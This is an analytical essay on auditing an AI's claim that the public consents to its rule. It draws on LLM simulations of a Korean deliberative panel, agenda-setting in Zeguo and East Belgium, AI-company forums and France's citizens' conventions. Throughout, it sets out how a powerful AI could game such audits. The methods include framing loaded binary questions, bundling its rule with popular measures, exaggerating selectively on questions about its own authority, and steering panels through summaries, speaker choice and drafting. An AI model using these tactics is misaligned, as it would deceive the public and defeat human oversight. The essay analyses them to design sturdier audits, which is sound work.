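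When Jang and colleagues asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, knowledge that should have helped their predictions. To check whether it had affected the simulation, the researchers repeated it with an invented name for the plant. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final figure fell from 45.0% to 18.7%, so the real name may have been bringing its answers closer to the real result. An auditor who tests an AI on past panels has to expect that knowledge of the results may affect its predictions, and would do better to have the AI register its forecasts before new panels meet.

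### Where the errors came from

Part of the trouble was that the agents' opinions differed from the public's before any discussion. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave the models 640 fictional Korean profiles and eight questions from national surveys on the environment and the low birth rate, each offering a choice between two policies. On average, the models' answers were between 23 and 31 percentage points away from the population's. Real opinion on most of these questions was fairly evenly divided, so someone who guessed 50% every time would have missed by only about nine points.

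The agents also agreed with one another far more than real people did. For example, all of GPT-6-sol's agents preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. On the original questionnaires, which asked people to rank several options, two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same top two 4% to 8% of the time, while two of GPT-6-sol's agents from the same category did so 46% to 47% of the time. The model also did no better than chance at predicting which groups favoured a policy more. It matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. These errors would be a serious defect in an estimate of consent, because the simulation might leave out the people most likely to refuse an AI's rule.

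Adding a life story to the profiles did not make GPT-6-sol's predictions more accurate. Its average error was 41 points with no profile, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with a life story added. The life stories were fictional, so they contained no information about what any real person believed. Interviews with real people might improve the predictions.

A different problem with the simulated debates was that much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on other agents. Depending on the survey question being debated, 35% to 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed position. But for five of the six models, the groups' final positions were on average nearly the same when no agent could read what the others had written. Two other AI models graded the transcripts on the quality of their reasoning, respect and concern for the common good, and gave these monologues marks at least as high as the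 debates. A company could show an auditor thousands of thoughtful transcripts in which simulated citizens come to accept the AI's rule and still provide almost no evidence about real citizens.

The agents' responses to an argument also depended on its stated source. On Shin-Kori, the researchers gave each agent the same statement against its current position under different labels. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the statement was labeled as their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. Agents that discount what other participants say are a poor model of a process that depends on people listening to each other.

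### Could an AI predict better than this?

The experiment has several limits that may have made the models look worse than they are. The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real one, with no moderators and no experts to question. Each agent had only five facts about the person it represented. The agents read summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, in place of a 70-page sourcebook and eleven lectures, so the summaries may have caused part of the drop in support after reading. Jang and colleagues tested simulated debate only on Korean questions, in three policy areas. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and several of the six models are small and cheap.

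They compared only the panels' totals, because they understood that the committee had not released individual records from the later surveys. But 김 and colleagues had followed the same 471 people through the first, third and fourth surveys. Someone with those records could check whether a model can predict which members would change their minds, which is harder than predicting the total.

The best evidence in favour of AI prediction comes from the same experiment. Earlier research cited by Jang and colleagues found that models given demographic profiles could reproduce some overall survey results. On Shin-Kori, the agents were good at ranking groups. In 21 comparisons, two real groups, defined by sex, age, region or party, differed by more than five points at the start. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna ranked the groups correctly in all 21, and the weakest models did so in 17. This is far better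 than on the national surveys, where the rankings were about no better than chance, perhaps because these profiles included party allegiance and nuclear power was a partisan issue. The predicted levels were still wrong by an average of 10 points per group for the two best models and 32 for the worst.

Jang and colleagues tested role-play, which is only one way to predict what a panel would decide. An AI could start from current polls, study how opinion moved in earlier deliberations, interview people, and forecast the total directly, without simulating 498 citizens. Even the crude forecast that opinion would not change was more accurate than the role-play. The Korean results therefore count heavily against simulated panels as evidence of consent, but only weakly against the idea that an AI could estimate consent accurately by other means.

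### How large an error a panel can catch

Suppose an AI claims that 60% of the public would agree to something after deliberating, and an auditor convenes a panel of 150 people to check. Even if the claim is exactly right, chance will move the panel's result. For a simple random sample, 95% of results fall within

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.078

or about 8 points either way. A result outside that range is evidence that the AI is wrong, provided the volunteers are not skewed and nobody has steered them.

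The formula assumes that people answer independently, which stops being true once they talk. Members of a discussion group hear the same stories and have the same moderator, so their final answers tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of the group and *r* is the correlation between members' answers. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, assumed here for illustration, the multiplier is 1.45 and the margin widens to about 9.5 points. The panel of 150 is then only as precise as a panel of about 103 people who never met. A correlation of 0.10 would widen the margin to almost 11 points.

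An auditor could estimate the correlation from how much the groups differ at the end, if each group has its own human moderator. If one AI moderated all the groups, it might push them all in the same direction by the same amount, and the auditor could not detect that from the differences between groups.

A margin of 9.5 points doesn't mean that the panel will catch every error larger than that. If the AI is wrong by exactly 9.5 points, bad luck will put the panel's result back inside the margin about half the time. To have an 80% chance of catching an error, when the AI claims a share *c* and the true share is *t*, the auditor needs this many people:

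*n* = [1.96√(*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.84√(*t*(1 − *t*))]² / (*c* − *t*)²

The table applies this to a claim of 60% that is too high.

| Size of the error | People needed if answers are independent | People needed in groups of ten, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 280 |
| 5 points | 760 | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 4,700 | 6,900 |
| 1 point | 19,000 | 27,000 |

Detecting an error half as large takes a panel roughly four times the size. A deliberative poll of average size, about 226 people, could not reliably detect a 10-point error once group effects are included, and would usually miss a 5-point error.

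The errors in the Shin-Kori simulation were mostly larger than that. Suppose we treat the final result after debate from each model's simulated panel as a forecast, and the true figure is 59.2%. A panel of 150 in groups of ten would catch DeepSeek-V4.1's 29-point error and Claude-Haiku-5.5's 22-point error almost every time. It would catch the errors of Qwen-3.8-flash, GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna, which were 14 to 16 points, between 84% and 92% of the time. It would catch GPT-4.1-mini's 10-point error only 55% of the time, but a panel of 471, the size of the real one, would catch it 96% of the time.

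Errors in the restated simulations would be harder to detect. Five of the six missed by between 5 and 8 points, and a panel of 150 would catch errors of that size between 20% and 36% of the time. The crude forecast of no change missed by 2.2 points, and an auditor would need roughly 4,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that error, even without group effects.

A panel large enough to show that a prediction is wrong may still be too small to show what the majority thinks. If 59.2% of a 150-person panel supported construction, the margin of error would put public support between just under 50% and almost 69%. The auditor could reject GPT-6-sol's prediction of 44.2%, but could not quite conclude that a majority of the public would support construction.

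In the running example, the AI claims 70% consent and the bar is 60%. If the true share were exactly 60%, an auditor would need an affordable panel of about 170 independent people, or about 250 in groups of ten, for an 80% chance of finding that 70% is too high. But if the AI claimed 62% and the truth were 58%, the same panel would probably miss the error, and the AI would pass when it should have failed. Checking an estimate that barely clears the bar takes a far larger panel than checking one that clears it comfortably.

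Auditors could pool results from many panels on different questions to look for a consistent bias. With 50 panels of 150 people each, they could probably detect an AI that overstated agreement by two points on average. However, an AI could forecast honestly on questions such as road pricing and school meals, and exaggerate only when the question is whether it should rule.

A larger panel can also make a skew among the volunteers more misleading. Suppose the AI is exactly right but the volunteers are three points less favourable than the public, even after quotas. A panel of 150 would seldom detect that gap, but a panel of 6,900 would almost always detect it and wrongly blame the AI.

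This matters little with the models that Jang and colleagues tested, since their simulated panels were wrong by more than any plausible skew among the volunteers. But those errors came from present models used in one way, and a future system might predict considered opinion to within a point or two. A panel would then be less accurate than the AI it was checking, and when the two disagreed by a few points, the auditor could not tell from the numbers which was wrong.

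## Who sets the agenda: Zeguo, East Belgium and the AI companies' forums

Even if an AI can predict a panel's answer to within a percentage point, it may have little evidence of consent, because the answer also depends on who chose the question. Suppose the AI asks, "Do you consent to this arrangement or to the present disorder?", with "this arrangement" meaning rule by the AI. A different organiser might ask, "Which of these five arrangements, or none?" The table describes an invented population whose answers to the two questions differ.

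| Share of people | Favourite of the five, or none | If offered only the AI's rule or the present disorder |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | The AI rules | The AI's rule |
| 32% | The AI advises and an elected government decides | The AI's rule |
| 7% | The AI rules for ten years, then voters decide whether to keep it | The AI's rule |
| 5% | The AI runs only hospitals and transport | The AI's rule |
| 4% | Several rival AIs share power | The AI's rule |
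| 20% | The AI advises and an elected government decides | The present disorder |
| 10% | None of them | The present disorder |

On the first question, 70% choose the AI's rule, as it predicted. On the second, 22% choose that rule and 52% choose an AI that only advises. Nobody changes their mind between the two questions. An auditor who put the AI's own question to a fresh panel would get about 70% again, however large the panel.

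The 70% is accurate, but it measures a preference between two options. Most of those people would rather have an option the AI left out, and some might find both unacceptable. A powerful AI might also be able to raise the figure by making the present more disorderly, without making its own rule any more attractive.

A longer list can be slanted too. Suppose the AI splits the adviser option into three (advising parliament, the cabinet or the courts) and the 52% divide evenly among them. The AI's rule is now the most popular option, with 22%. Asking people separately whether they would accept each option prevents this, but whoever writes the list may still leave options off it, as the drafters of Ireland's abortion ballot did at first.

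### Zeguo: residents rank the officials' list

Zeguo is a township in eastern China with about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants. In 2005 its officials had listed 30 possible building projects, mostly roads, parks and sewage works. Building them all would have cost 137 million yuan, but the officials expected to raise only 40 million. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) describes how the township's leaders promised to fund whichever projects a random sample rated highest after a one-day deliberative poll. According to Stanford Magazine's *It's Their Call*, the party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, had volunteered Zeguo for the experiment at a workshop the previous November.

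The officials controlled the agenda and much of the briefing. They designed the projects, and a committee of four officials, one from the city's propaganda department, organised the experts who drafted the briefing materials. These materials gave arguments for and against each project. Fishkin and colleagues helped with them, so they were assessing a poll they had helped to run.

Turnout was far higher than in the European assemblies. Of 275 people drawn from a household registration list, 257 came and 235 completed both surveys. But households could choose which member took part, and about two-thirds of the participants were men. The list probably also left out most of the migrants, in which case using it meant not counting them among the people of Zeguo.

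Participants rated each project from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating. The average rating for one sewage plan rose from 7.5 to 9.1, and for a main road through several villages from 8.3 to 9.2. The average for the second stage of a park meant to improve the town's image fell from 5.2 to 3.5. Ratings generally rose more for projects that would benefit the whole township than for those that would help a few villages. The local people's congress approved the results, and the government built only the twelve top-ranked projects. The results surprised Jiang, who had expected more support for roads and image projects and less for sewage treatment.

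The day's discussion changed fewer of the winners than these shifts suggest. By Fishkin and colleagues' published averages, ten of the final top twelve projects were already in the top twelve before the discussion. An ordinary survey about the same 30 projects would therefore have picked nearly the same winners. A different list could have changed the result far more than the discussion did, and the list used did not include a clinic, a tax cut or a different government.

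*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) argues that such polls are part of a wider pattern in which rulers let citizens reason together and take guidance from them, but choose the subject and the place themselves. The discussion can be quite genuine. He and Warren suggest that rulers would want it because it tells them what people prefer, channels protest into places they control, helps them answer charges of corruption, and spreads the blame for painful decisions. Jiang likewise said of Zeguo that he had given up some power over the final decision, but "we gain more power back", because people would accept the policy more readily.

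He and Warren consider two directions this could take. Deliberation might make authoritarian rule more stable, which they expect in the short term, or it might slowly democratise the system, as people come to expect a say and officials resort to votes when discussion fails to settle a conflict. They know of no regime that has become democratic this way. Agendas have widened, though. In 2008 participants in another Zeguo poll considered the town's whole budget, and by the mid-2010s forums elsewhere in China were debating land seizures and compensation, whereas earlier ones had dealt with matters like tourism. The authorities still usually decided which subjects to open to discussion.

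An AI could run thousands of panels like Zeguo's, on bus routes and hospital budgets, and follow every decision they made. People might be sincerely pleased with the results. This record would be good evidence that the AI keeps its promises, but poor evidence that people consent to its rule, since none of the panels could reject that rule.

### East Belgium: citizens choose the question

East Belgium (Ostbelgien), the German-speaking Community of Belgium, has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, with powers over health and education. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to let a standing council of citizens choose the subjects for a series of citizens' assemblies. Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped design the original rules, set them out in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2020).

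East Belgium's citizens' council has 24 members, picked by lottery from people who have already served on an assembly. The council chooses each subject, words the question, appoints the moderators and sets up the committee that compiles the briefing. It decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. A separate assembly of 25 to 50 people, also picked by lottery, then answers the question, by consensus or a four-fifths majority. Parliament doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but its committee must discuss them in public with the assembly's members, give reasons for rejecting any of them, and report on progress a year later.

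newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019) reports that the experts who proposed this model wanted to separate the people who set the agenda from those who decide on the proposals. Anyone who wanted a particular result would then have to influence two groups of citizens.

*Themenaufruf*, the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft's guide for residents who want to suggest a topic, also requires a problem that could have various solutions. It excludes yes-or-no and either-or questions, and recommends a form like "What could be done to improve situation X?" This would rule out both "this arrangement or the present disorder" and "Do you consent to the AI's rule?", though an audit eventually has to ask a question like the second. A panel could begin with the open question, draw up its own options, and vote on each at the end.

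The council has kept working through a pandemic and a change of government. The first six assemblies dealt with care, inclusive education, housing, digital technology, the integration of immigrants and pupils' emotional skills. The seventh, on old age, presented its recommendations in December 2025, according to the committee records of the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft. The eighth, on land use, began in September 2026 with about 30 people and five planned meetings, the broadcaster BRF reported in *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*. In November the council invited all residents to propose and vote on topics for 2027 (BRF, *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*).

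*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form. Seven of the 14 recommendations from the assembly on care had some effect, including scholarships for student nurses and relatives' councils in care homes. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits the citizens with a ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025. One panel had proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total one.

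Some of these changes might have happened anyway. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), a review by the researchers who follow the project, mentions that early recommendations often described things that already existed in part, or were too vague to turn into law. This is a drawback of letting citizens choose the agenda. A sponsor usually knows better than they do which decisions are coming up and what is feasible, and a superintelligence would know far better still.

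Parliament has since taken back part of the agenda. About five years after the original law, it changed the rules so that at least one topic must come from its own Bureau, in which all the parties sit. Pesch, a reporter for the broadcaster BRF, adds that the council may choose from three suggestions. Parliament made the change for a sensible reason, because it wanted citizens' advice on matters it was about to deal with. Velghe and colleagues see the benefit but think parliament's control over the agenda needs watching. An AI could just as sensibly ask the council to choose among subjects on which the AI is ready to act, and those subjects might never include the AI's own authority.

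The council was never fully independent of politicians. Niessen and Reuchamps point out that politicians and experts designed the scheme without involving citizens. Each of the six parties appointed a member of the first council, and the council needs the Bureau's permission to choose a subject outside the Community's powers. A similar council auditing an AI would need an explicit right to ask whether the AI should rule at all.

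East Belgium's system would have other weaknesses if the AI could reach the public. The AI could draft thousands of topic proposals and canvass for votes on them. Every proposer must give a name and a local address, which would stop the AI from inventing residents but not from persuading real ones to submit its proposals. Parliament has also dropped a rule that residents' proposals needed 100 signatures, because few proposals reached that number. Council members, who choose the questions, have all served on earlier assemblies, so an AI that had briefed those assemblies would have had a chance to influence them.

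### Forums run for AI companies

AI companies have held public consultations about their products and have generally framed the questions themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews several of these consultations in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2022 Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to consult nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment on its virtual-reality platform. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI. Their subjects included how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep data.

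Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford lab, reports in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a recurring theme of the two AI forums was that people accepted various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. This resembles conditional consent, but only to particular uses. Neither Siu nor Landemore lists among the forums' subjects whether Meta should offer chatbots at all, or who should control a company that does. Someone who objected to the whole enterprise could still have sincerely agreed that users should know when they are talking to a machine.

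OpenAI left the choice of method more open. In 2023 it funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it never came close to the scale OpenAI's reach could support.

Anthropic's exercise that year gave participants the most control over content. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, it gathered principles for an AI's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas the model's answers were less biased than those of the standard version, whose principles the company had written. But a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new "constitution" for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. The company had put an open question to the public once and remained free to decide whether to do so again.

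In 2025 Anthropic also had an AI interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews would be weak evidence of consent, because they excluded people who refuse to use Claude, and asking people what they hope to use AI for encourages them to take its presence for granted. An AI that measured consent to its rule among people who already rely on it would have both problems.

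In September 2025, Siu described the Stanford lab's plans for its newest forum, to be held that autumn with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. Its subject was AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. One company would find it harder to slant the questions towards its own product in such a group. Still, all six could profit if people accept agents, so none has much reason to ask whether people would rather do without them. Siu expects the forum to show the companies what users want and to help them gain trust and legitimacy, much as Jiang hoped to gain legitimacy in Zeguo. She also thinks voluntary experiments are not enough.

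Claudia Chwalisz, who wrote the OECD's good-practice principles, is more doubtful about such exercises. In a speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she objects that the labs set the agenda, often leave out key questions, and treat the results as advice. Some also screened out people who knew little about AI. She asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can be real oversight, or is only a sophisticated way to seek legitimacy.

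Her complaints about the agenda and about power can be separated. Zeguo's officials committed to following the participants' answer but kept control of the question. In 2023 Anthropic let people write the principles but did not commit to using them. East Belgium's council mostly controls the question, but parliament can reject the answer if it gives reasons. For an audit, control of the question probably matters more than legal power. A panel can publicly contradict an AI's claim without legal power, but it can't test the claim by voting on the wrong question, even if the vote is binding.

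Landemore proposes using the companies' reach for a much more open consultation. Their chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it must never do, and who should govern it. People could reject the technology outright in their answers. AI models would condense the answers into a draft global constitution within months, and slower human assemblies could later amend or replace it. But the draft would set the assemblies' agenda, and the models might leave out an objection that millions of people had raised.

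Landemore acknowledges that the models are not neutral, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 of them with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. As a partial remedy, she proposes having several models debate the draft so that there is a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control all the models. More simply, people could check the draft by reading a random sample of the original answers. If 5% of respondents wanted no AI government, readers should find that view in about 50 of every 1,000 answers, and could see whether the draft had left it out.

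## France: how organisers and experts shaped two citizens' conventions

Citizens who control their own question still need other people to find speakers, run the discussions and turn ideas into usable text. France's two best-known conventions had a great deal of this help. A team of 30 social scientists observed it at the first convention and reported their findings in Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*.

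### The climate convention and its helpers

The Citizens' Convention for Climate grew out of the Yellow Vest protests of 2018, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the convention's measures "without filter" to a referendum, the government or parliament. In return, he wanted texts that were ready to become law. In a letter, the prime minister asked for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He called the procedure "co-construction" but did not specify who would work together or what they would produce.

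About 150 citizens took part, chosen by lottery with quotas for traits such as age, education and type of job. No quota covered views on climate change, and the members were more worried about the environment and more trusting of other people than the French public.

A governance committee set the agenda and procedures. The prime minister named its two co-chairs, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 others from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. Two more seats rotated among convention members. The committee appointed 19 technical and six legal advisers. Professional facilitators led the discussions, and three "guarantors" checked that the process was fair. Giraudet and colleagues know of no other assembly with so many supervising bodies.

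Members worked in five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Between weekends, the facilitators compiled each group's proposals, the technical advisers assessed them, and the legal advisers rewrote them in legal language. Each group started its next session from the rewritten version. In June 2020, after nine months and €6.7 million, the convention approved 149 measures and rejected one, a 28-hour working week.

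### Where non-members influenced the result

The five themes all concerned the use of energy, so members had little discussion of its production, including the future of nuclear power, which supplies most of France's electricity. A member who wanted more reactors, or fewer, had no obvious group in which to propose it. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a panel that had more freedom, but only late in the process, when its members chose the themes of their seventh round of meetings and could propose new ones.

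The committee also chose most of the speakers. Assemblies usually let an independent advisory group pick the first experts and then let members ask for others, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). French members did ask, but on several occasions nobody followed up their requests. The committee did not always explain why it had invited someone, or make clear who was an academic and who was an advocate. Experts on the same subject typically spoke in turn, without a chance to challenge each other's evidence. This gave the committee a good deal of power, because 92% of the 65 members who answered a survey at the last session named outside experts among the main sources of their opinions.

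The researchers saw some experts push for certain measures and dismiss others, and facilitators only sometimes stepped in. One of the committee's co-chairs spoke as an expert, and a guarantor, whose job was to ensure impartiality, gave members opinions on some measures.

The convention had legal advisers because Macron had promised to pass on its texts unchanged. The texts therefore had to be written as law, which few members could do themselves. The members' report ran to 460 pages, with many legal appendices. Giraudet and colleagues think the measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected the experts' views. Others, such as lower speed limits and regulation of the food industry, were quite different from what most experts had suggested. The proposal to make "ecocide" a crime went beyond what the prime minister had asked for.

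Members lacked technical advice where they perhaps needed it most. The advisers rated the effect of each group of measures from low to high, and members received these ratings only days before the final vote. Nobody had estimated the combined effect, so members approved 149 measures without knowing whether they would meet the 40% target.

The voting procedure also raised the approval rates. Members voted on 44 blocks of between one and 13 measures, under rules they had learned a few hours earlier. All but two of the blocks got at least 85% approval. Many members had objected that they wanted to vote on each measure separately. Grouping measures can change the result. Suppose a block contains three measures, and each third of the members badly wants a different one and mildly dislikes the other two. Every measure would lose by two to one if voted on separately, but the block could pass unanimously.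 An AI that arranged the ballot could use this to get its own rule approved, by putting it in a block with something popular such as free medical treatment.

### A few members end a debate

Members defied the organisers most openly over the carbon tax. In a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 respondents supported raising the tax to limit emissions, and the committee planned a special group to discuss it. At the second session, while economists were presenting the arguments for and against, a few members interrupted angrily to say they had not come to make up for the government's failure on the tax. One cited a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden agenda. The researchers decided that a few of their questions could seem biased, and reworded them.

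The convention never returned to the subject. In the final session, 57% of the 105 who voted favoured waiting five years before discussing a tax increase, and 28% opposed waiting. The two questions differ, since somebody could support a higher tax in principle and still want to delay the discussion, but Giraudet and colleagues conclude that support had dropped.

They count the episode as evidence that members were free to change the agenda. It's also evidence that a handful of people could end discussion of a subject for everyone, including the half of the respondents who had initially favoured the tax. An AI that wanted to keep a panel from considering an alternative to its rule might only need to make a few forceful members suspicious of whoever was presenting the alternative.

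### Useful support or steering?

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the helpers contributed a lot but left members responsible for the result. Members selected the ideas, and the advisers worked them into detailed proposals. Members also resisted what they disliked. They dropped the carbon tax, complained about a separate group for issues that cut across the themes until the committee abolished it, and refused to send most of their measures to a referendum, although prominent members of the committee had encouraged them to.

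The members' answers mostly support this reading. In the last survey, they commonly said that the facilitators and experts had clarified what members meant. They much less often said that any of these bodies had proposed measures the citizens had not thought of. They said this most often about outside experts, nearly four times as often as about the governance committee.

The organisers naturally took a favourable view too. In *Citizen's Climate Convention*, a report by two of them, Pisani-Ferry (2020), who had advised one of the committee's co-chairs, argues that rich and varied information allows citizens to overcome some of their divisions and produce precise proposals. Her argument is plausible despite her role, since 150 people with no help would hardly have produced a draft law on building renovation.

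But the evidence of resistance only shows that members could resist what they noticed, such as an unpopular tax, colleagues leaving their group, and last-minute voting rules. Giraudet and colleagues describe no similar revolt over the lack of a theme on energy supply, or over experts who never had to answer each other. The surveys have the same limitation, because members can't report an influence they didn't notice. Also, only about 40% of members answered the last survey.

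Trust may have made some influence harder to see. The facilitators tried to avoid conflict and preferred consensus to interim votes. Each member had helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures and had to take the rest largely on trust. By the end, members' confidence in the other groups' work averaged 7.8 out of 10. The researchers think this trust helps to explain the high approval rates, but it would have had the same effect if one of the groups had been badly misled.

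The view that organisers and experts supported the members is therefore convincing for many individual measures, which members chose and sometimes insisted on against advice. But the view that they steered the members seems stronger for the range of measures members considered.

Observation alone can't show how much the organisers and experts influenced the two French conventions, because neither was repeated with different ones. The Irish pilot assembly helps only a little, because it compared attending with reading, while an auditor would want to compare one set of experts with another.

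One way to do this is to split a panel at random and give each half different speakers. With 75 people in each half and opinion near 50%, the smallest difference that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(0.25/75 + 0.25/75) = 0.23

or 23 points, where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier for panel sizes. If people in the same discussion group of ten come to resemble each other, with the correlation of 0.05 assumed before, it rises to about 28 points. A choice of speakers that moved opinion by 10 points would probably escape notice, even though 10 points is the whole distance between the AI's 70% and the 60% bar. Repeating the experiment over many panels would help, as long as the same people or the same AI had chosen the speakers each time.

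### What the wider public thought

The researchers also surveyed two samples of about 1,000 people, one just before the convention published its proposals and one some months later. They asked about the measures that might have gone to a referendum, and more than 65% of respondents supported every one. Yet Giraudet and colleagues say in their summary that the convention "failed to generate significant support among the broader public". The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the second is about the convention itself rather than its measures. Many people thought the government would adopt only the measures it liked. Among those in the second sample who had heard of the convention, 74% doubted that its members were representative.

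Only 22% of respondents in the first survey and 42% in the second had heard of the convention, so the public can't have backed the measures mainly out of deference to the panel. The agreement between the public and the panel is some evidence that the organisers had not led members to conclusions the public would reject. It is weaker evidence than a referendum would provide, because respondents had not been through a campaign in which opponents explained the drawbacks they would face.

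Members could have asked for that test, but majorities of between 60% and 80% voted against a referendum on their technical measures. They agreed to one only on ecocide and two constitutional changes. Some argued that the public would not be as "enlightened" as they had become, or would simply vote for or against Macron. Others dreaded having to campaign. Their decision clearly illustrates Lafont's worry about panels as shortcuts. A panel that had come to agree with an AI might likewise decide that people outside could not be trusted with the question.

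Members also made little use of the roughly 3,400 contributions that the public sent through the convention's website, because they already had too much to read.

Macron then accepted all but three of the 149 measures, vetoing the lower motorway speed limit and two others. The government rewrote many of the accepted measures before parliament saw them, and estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target. At a follow-up session in 2021, members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. They remained more positive about citizens' assemblies in general, giving them an average of 7.6.

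### The convention on the end of life

The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), the state advisory body that had hosted the first convention, also organised the second. Its 184 members met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. The prime minister asked them whether the existing arrangements for the end of life suited the different situations people face, or whether changes were needed. The prime minister did not mention assisted dying in the question or set a target for the answer to meet.

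Members heard nearly 60 experts and other speakers, according to the final report published by CESE, which hosted the convention. Members say in the report that they worked in complete independence. Neither they nor CESE are neutral about this, and the report is much weaker evidence about steering than the study of the climate convention. It is more useful as an example of how to record disagreement.

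*La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reported that an early vote in February went 75% to 19% in favour of opening access to "active assistance in dying". According to CESE, 167 members attended that vote. In the final votes, 76% were in favour and 23% against. After six more weeks of work, support was almost unchanged and opposition was slightly larger, probably because undecided members had decided against it.

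The report includes the arguments of the 23% who were opposed. They argue that few people know the existing law of 2016 and that hospitals only partly apply it. They fear for people who depend on others, and predict that any conditions will gradually be dropped because each will look unfair to those it excludes. Members had formed eight opinion groups, ranging from those who wanted only the current law to those who wanted access for anybody capable of deciding. The report presents each position separately, starting with the opponents'. One member, Jean-Noël Jourdan, later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that 184 citizens could not possibly agree on a single position.

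The opponents seem to have found this fair. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert* reports that 92% approved the report as a whole. If 23% opposed assisted dying and only 8% didn't approve the report, about two-thirds of the opponents must have accepted a document whose main conclusion they rejected. The same check would be useful in an audit. If the people who refuse an AI's rule don't recognise their reasons in the panel's report, whoever wrote it has probably represented them unfairly.

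The ballots also show that a vote on details can undercount opponents. Members voted on which form of assistance would be most suitable, and one option was "I am opposed to opening access". Only 18% chose it, five points fewer than had voted no to the principle. Some opponents had apparently picked the form they disliked least. If a panel voted on whether an AI should rule and then on how it should rule, the second vote might undercount objectors in the same way.

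Parliament took three more years. The National Assembly passed the law on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, after the Senate had rejected it three times (Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026)). It also passed a separate law on palliative care (Lombard's *Lois sur la fin de vie* (2026)). The assisted-dying law covers adults with a grave, incurable and life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase. Patients must be able to make a free and informed choice, and psychological suffering alone does not qualify them. They must take the lethal substance themselves unless physically unable to (AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026)).

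That rule is close to what 28% of the convention preferred, which was assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception. A larger group, 40%, wanted patients to choose freely between the two. Saying that 76% of informed citizens backed this law would therefore be an overstatement, though many of the 40% would presumably accept it as better than nothing.

Nobody can use the law yet because it needs decrees to take effect. The health minister said in November that these would come in January 2027 (Blick, *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur*, 2026). By 2 December the government had a draft covering the whole procedure, according to Robillard's *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (2026).

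### Jobs for a superintelligence

A superintelligence asked to help a panel could take over nearly every job that the climate convention's helpers did. The table lists the main jobs.

| Task | Who did it for the climate convention | What an AI could influence by doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the subject into themes | Governance committee | Which options anyone works on |
| Choosing speakers | Governance committee | Which facts and objections members hear |
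| Summarising messages from the public | Governance committee | Which objections look common |
| Compiling proposals between meetings | Facilitators | Whose ideas survive |
| Estimating effects | Technical advisers | Which options look workable |
| Writing the legal text | Legal advisers | What members have actually agreed to |
| Grouping measures for the vote | The steering bodies | Whether members can reject one without losing the others |

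Members of an audit panel would have good reasons to ask an AI for help. An AI could have read all 3,400 messages from the public and estimated the combined effect of the 149 measures before the vote. That would have fixed two of the convention's worst failings. French members wanted expert help and were grateful for it, and panel members would probably feel the same about an AI that was patient and nearly always right. Their gratitude would be weak evidence about whether the AI had steered them.

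The human helpers were also separate people who sometimes obstructed one another. When an adviser pushed too hard, a facilitator might take the members' side. If one AI did all seven jobs, no other helper could oppose it in this way. It could influence the outcome through small changes in several jobs, such as a slightly narrow list of themes, a slightly pessimistic estimate for one option and a convenient clause in the draft.

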